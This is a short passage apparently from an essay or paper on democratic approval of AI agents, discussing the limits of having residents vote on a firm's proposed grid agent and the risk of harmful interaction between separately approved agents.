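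Even for the grid agent, the mechanism solves only part of the earlier voting problem. People vote for or against the agent the firm proposes, so no cycle can arise, but the firm decides whether that agent favours cheap, clean or reliable power. Someone also has to decide who counts as affected, which Chandra and colleagues treat as a question to settle beforehand.

The model covers one agent at a time. Residents could approve a grid agent and an electricity-trading agent, each on good evidence, and still be harmed by how the two interact. To avoid this, the city would have to put both agents to a single vote and give them a shared budget, which would be difficult if they belonged to different firms.
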